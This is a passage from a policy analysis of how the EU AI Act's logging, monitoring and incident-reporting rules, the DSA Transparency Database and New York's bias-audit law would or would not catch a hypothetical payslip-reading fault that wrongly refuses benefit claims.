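4. *Incident reports.* Article 73 tells the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established that the system caused it or probably did. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

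These duties were to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging and retention rules to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so these two articles will probably have no practical effect until those rules apply.

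A system already in use on the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the office had installed its system in 2026 and later updated only the payslip reader, it could argue that the update was not a significant change.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". An authority might decide that the poor record of the porter's claim, with its model number and the word "refuse", does not meet this requirement,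 but the wording leaves that open.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record relevant events, but it does not specify whether every decision needs a full trace or whether a sample, such as one in a hundred, is enough. It also does not require decisions to be linked to the results of appeals.

Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the organisation. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists common log fields, including the model version, settings, inputs and outputs. These would considerably help someone investigating the payslip fault. The list does not include appeal results or a case's chance of being selected for an audit.

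The six-month minimum is long enough to preserve the renter's record until her appeal succeeded after 108 days, but too short to preserve the first cases of a failure like Michigan's, which lasted 22 months. Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might be able to read how a system was designed long after its operator had deleted all records of its decisions.

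Article 72 is the most likely of the four to lead someone to the fault, because it requires analysis as well as storage. But the provider writes the plan, and the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a company that sold the office its system might never see the appeal results. The Commission was going to set a binding template for these plans, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. A provider could use that flexibility to compare error rates for dozens of groups, or to monitor only the overall rate.

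### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill some of these gaps. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that two draft standards cover logging together, with ISO/IEC 24970 supplying the international technical specification and prEN 18229-1 connecting it to the AI Act.

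When Smith wrote on 5 June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry, an earlier stage. Their European publication is planned for 14 June and 30 May 2027 respectively, about six months before benefits systems must comply.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, circulated in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. It lists events that should trigger a record, such as software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and model drift (a gradual change in how a model behaves). The system's documentation must justify the choice of events and recommend how often to log them. So an office could still sample its logs, but it would have to explain why.

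Most of these triggers would miss the payslip fault. The payslip reader does not crash when it records four-weekly pay as fortnightly, and £2,253 is an ordinary monthly income. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, much of the information to log is error codes, the severity of errors and how the system recovered from them. A drift monitor might catch the fault, because "four-weekly" disappears from the log after the update, but only if somebody had set it to watch pay periods.

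prEN 18229-1, or CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more demanding in some ways. It counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, which would cover a claim that arrives and never gets a decision. It also calls for continual reassessment of which events to log. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its source, a better rule for slow failures than a fixed six months. But the provider must have foreseen the harm, and it might regard a refused benefit as reversible because the office can pay the money later.

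The draft's definition of traceability leaves a larger gap. For the purposes of Article 12, a system is traceable if enough of its functioning can be reconstructed to verify that it matched the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. Payslip reader 5.3 would pass this test because it is the released version and is reading payslips, as intended. The log would show the system working as designed, even though the fault is in the design.

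### The payslip fault under the AI Act

If the office logs the pay period and the reader version for every claim, the evidence exists from the first day. But none of the four articles requires anyone to count pay periods by version. Unless the provider's monitoring plan includes a suitable comparison, the first clue may come when the porter wins his appeal on 2 July, 12 weeks after his refusal.

An investigator could then trace the fault, but the provider might not have to report it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The 2,900 wrong refusals a month would probably qualify only if they breached those laws, and lawyers could disagree about whether they did. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when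 somebody becomes aware of the incident, so it does not lead to earlier discovery.

Authorities can ask for the logs, and the Omnibus also confirms that equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain records through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for these systems. But a regulator has little reason to ask about the payslip reader unless it suspects a problem. The EU's AI Office can order a company to retain data for the systems the office itself supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. This would prevent the loss of evidence once an investigation had begun.

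Article 86 of the Act might expose the fault sooner. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, including the main elements of the decision. If the office told the porter that it had refused him because he earned £2,253 a month, he would know at once that the figure was wrong. But he would have to ask for the explanation, and officials would still have to notice that other claimants were reporting the same mistake.

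### A public log of moderation decisions

The EU has already tried publishing decisions in bulk. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), all but small online platforms must send the Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove a post, make it harder to find, suspend an account or impose a similar restriction. The statements go into the DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023 and has received billions.

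Each statement lists the platform, the restriction, its legal or contractual ground, the type of content and the relevant dates. It also indicates whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. The platform must leave out personal data, and the database does not include the post itself.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They could compare how much each platform moderated, on what grounds, how quickly and with how much automation. They also checked the records against the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X.

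*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs) examined 156 million statements and found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The database doesn't show why. TikTok's users may break more rules, TikTok may enforce its rules more strictly, or the two companies may count decisions differently. X also reported using no automation. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues) examined 131 million statements and concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms too much discretion over what they disclose.

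None of these researchers could determine from the database how many removals were wrong, because it does not include the posts. It also omits decisions to leave a post alone, so researchers cannot use it to find harmful content that a platform missed.

The DSA does not apply to benefits, but a similar database of refusals would have the same weaknesses. If the office normally refuses 120,000 claims a month, the payslip fault would raise that by 2.4%, to 122,900. An outsider who knew how many claims the office had received would see that this was far more than chance variation. From the refusals alone, she could not distinguish the fault from a slight rise in applications. To find the cause, she would also need the claims' pay periods and reader versions.

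### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, takes a different approach. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often

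The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Women with a career break | 100 | 0 | 0% | Not required |
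| Other women | 900 | 360 | 40% | Not required |

The law sets no minimum ratio, but American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The ratio for women is 0.90, above that threshold, even though the tool rejects every woman who has had a career break. The ratios for race and ethnicity would not reveal this either if those 100 women were spread evenly across the categories. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

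An impact ratio also compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, without measuring how often the tool is right. A tool that rejected half the qualified men and half the qualified women could have a perfect ratio.

If the benefits office published such ratios, the payslip fault would barely change them. Suppose half its claimants are women and it normally approves 88% of each sex. Even if all 2,900 people it wrongly refused were women, their approval rate would fall only to 87.4%, and the ratio of their rate to men's would fall only to 0.99. A fault that began just after one yearly audit could also run for a year before the next audit.

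#### Who checks the employers

Many employers publish nothing. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

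The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reported in December 2025 that the department received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. When his auditors made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

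Complaints, like appeals, are a poor way to detect systemic failures here, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software screened her application and knows even less about how it treated everyone else.

### What each regime would reveal

| Rule, applied to the payslip fault | Would the required records expose it? | To whom? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: logs | Only if they include pay periods and reader versions | The office and the provider; authorities on request | When somebody looks, if the logs still exist |
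| AI Act: monitoring | Only if the plan compares suitable groups | The provider | Depends on the plan |
| AI Act: incident report | No, because someone must find the fault first | The authorities | Up to 15 days after discovery, if it counts as serious |
| Public database like the DSA's | No, only a small rise in refusals | Anyone | Soon after the refusals |
| Bias audit like New York's | No | Anyone | At the next yearly audit |

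### The case against heavier duties

The EU's legislators accepted part of this case when they postponed the AI Act's rules. The Omnibus attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. CEN-CENELEC's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. It also states that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, which is a good argument against a long list of compulsory fields.

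Short records cost little to store, though, and version numbers and links between records are useful whatever goes wrong. Plans, documentation and outside audits cost more, and small companies find them hardest to afford because they spread the expense over fewer decisions. A law could tie some duties to the number of people a system affects, since an organisation that makes 200 decisions a year can check them all by hand.

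The privacy objection is harder to answer, but the Omnibus offers a compromise for sensitive data such as ethnicity. Providers and deployers may use such data to find and correct bias when no other data would work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. An office that has deleted the data cannot use them to check whether its next update harms the same group. The Omnibus imposes no new duty to look for bias. Pay periods are not legally sensitive, so privacy law is a weaker reason for leaving them out.

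Critics can also point to the DSA database as evidence that more records do not necessarily bring more understanding. Researchers read it, but they could not determine how often platforms were wrong because its billions of statements did not include the underlying posts. The best reply is to require checking as well as recording, as the United States already does for food benefits. A similar rule for automated decisions could require a random audit against ground truth, extra checks after every update, and publication of the results.

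Checking ten claims in each of 30 groups, as the benefits office plans to do, would cost just £750 a month, but it would expose the payslip fault only if some of the groups were defined by pay period. A regulator could not have known in advance to group claims that way either, so a rule would have to leave the choice of groups partly to the people who know what changed in the latest update. Those people work for the organisation being inspected, and New York's experience suggests that someone else would need to check their choices.
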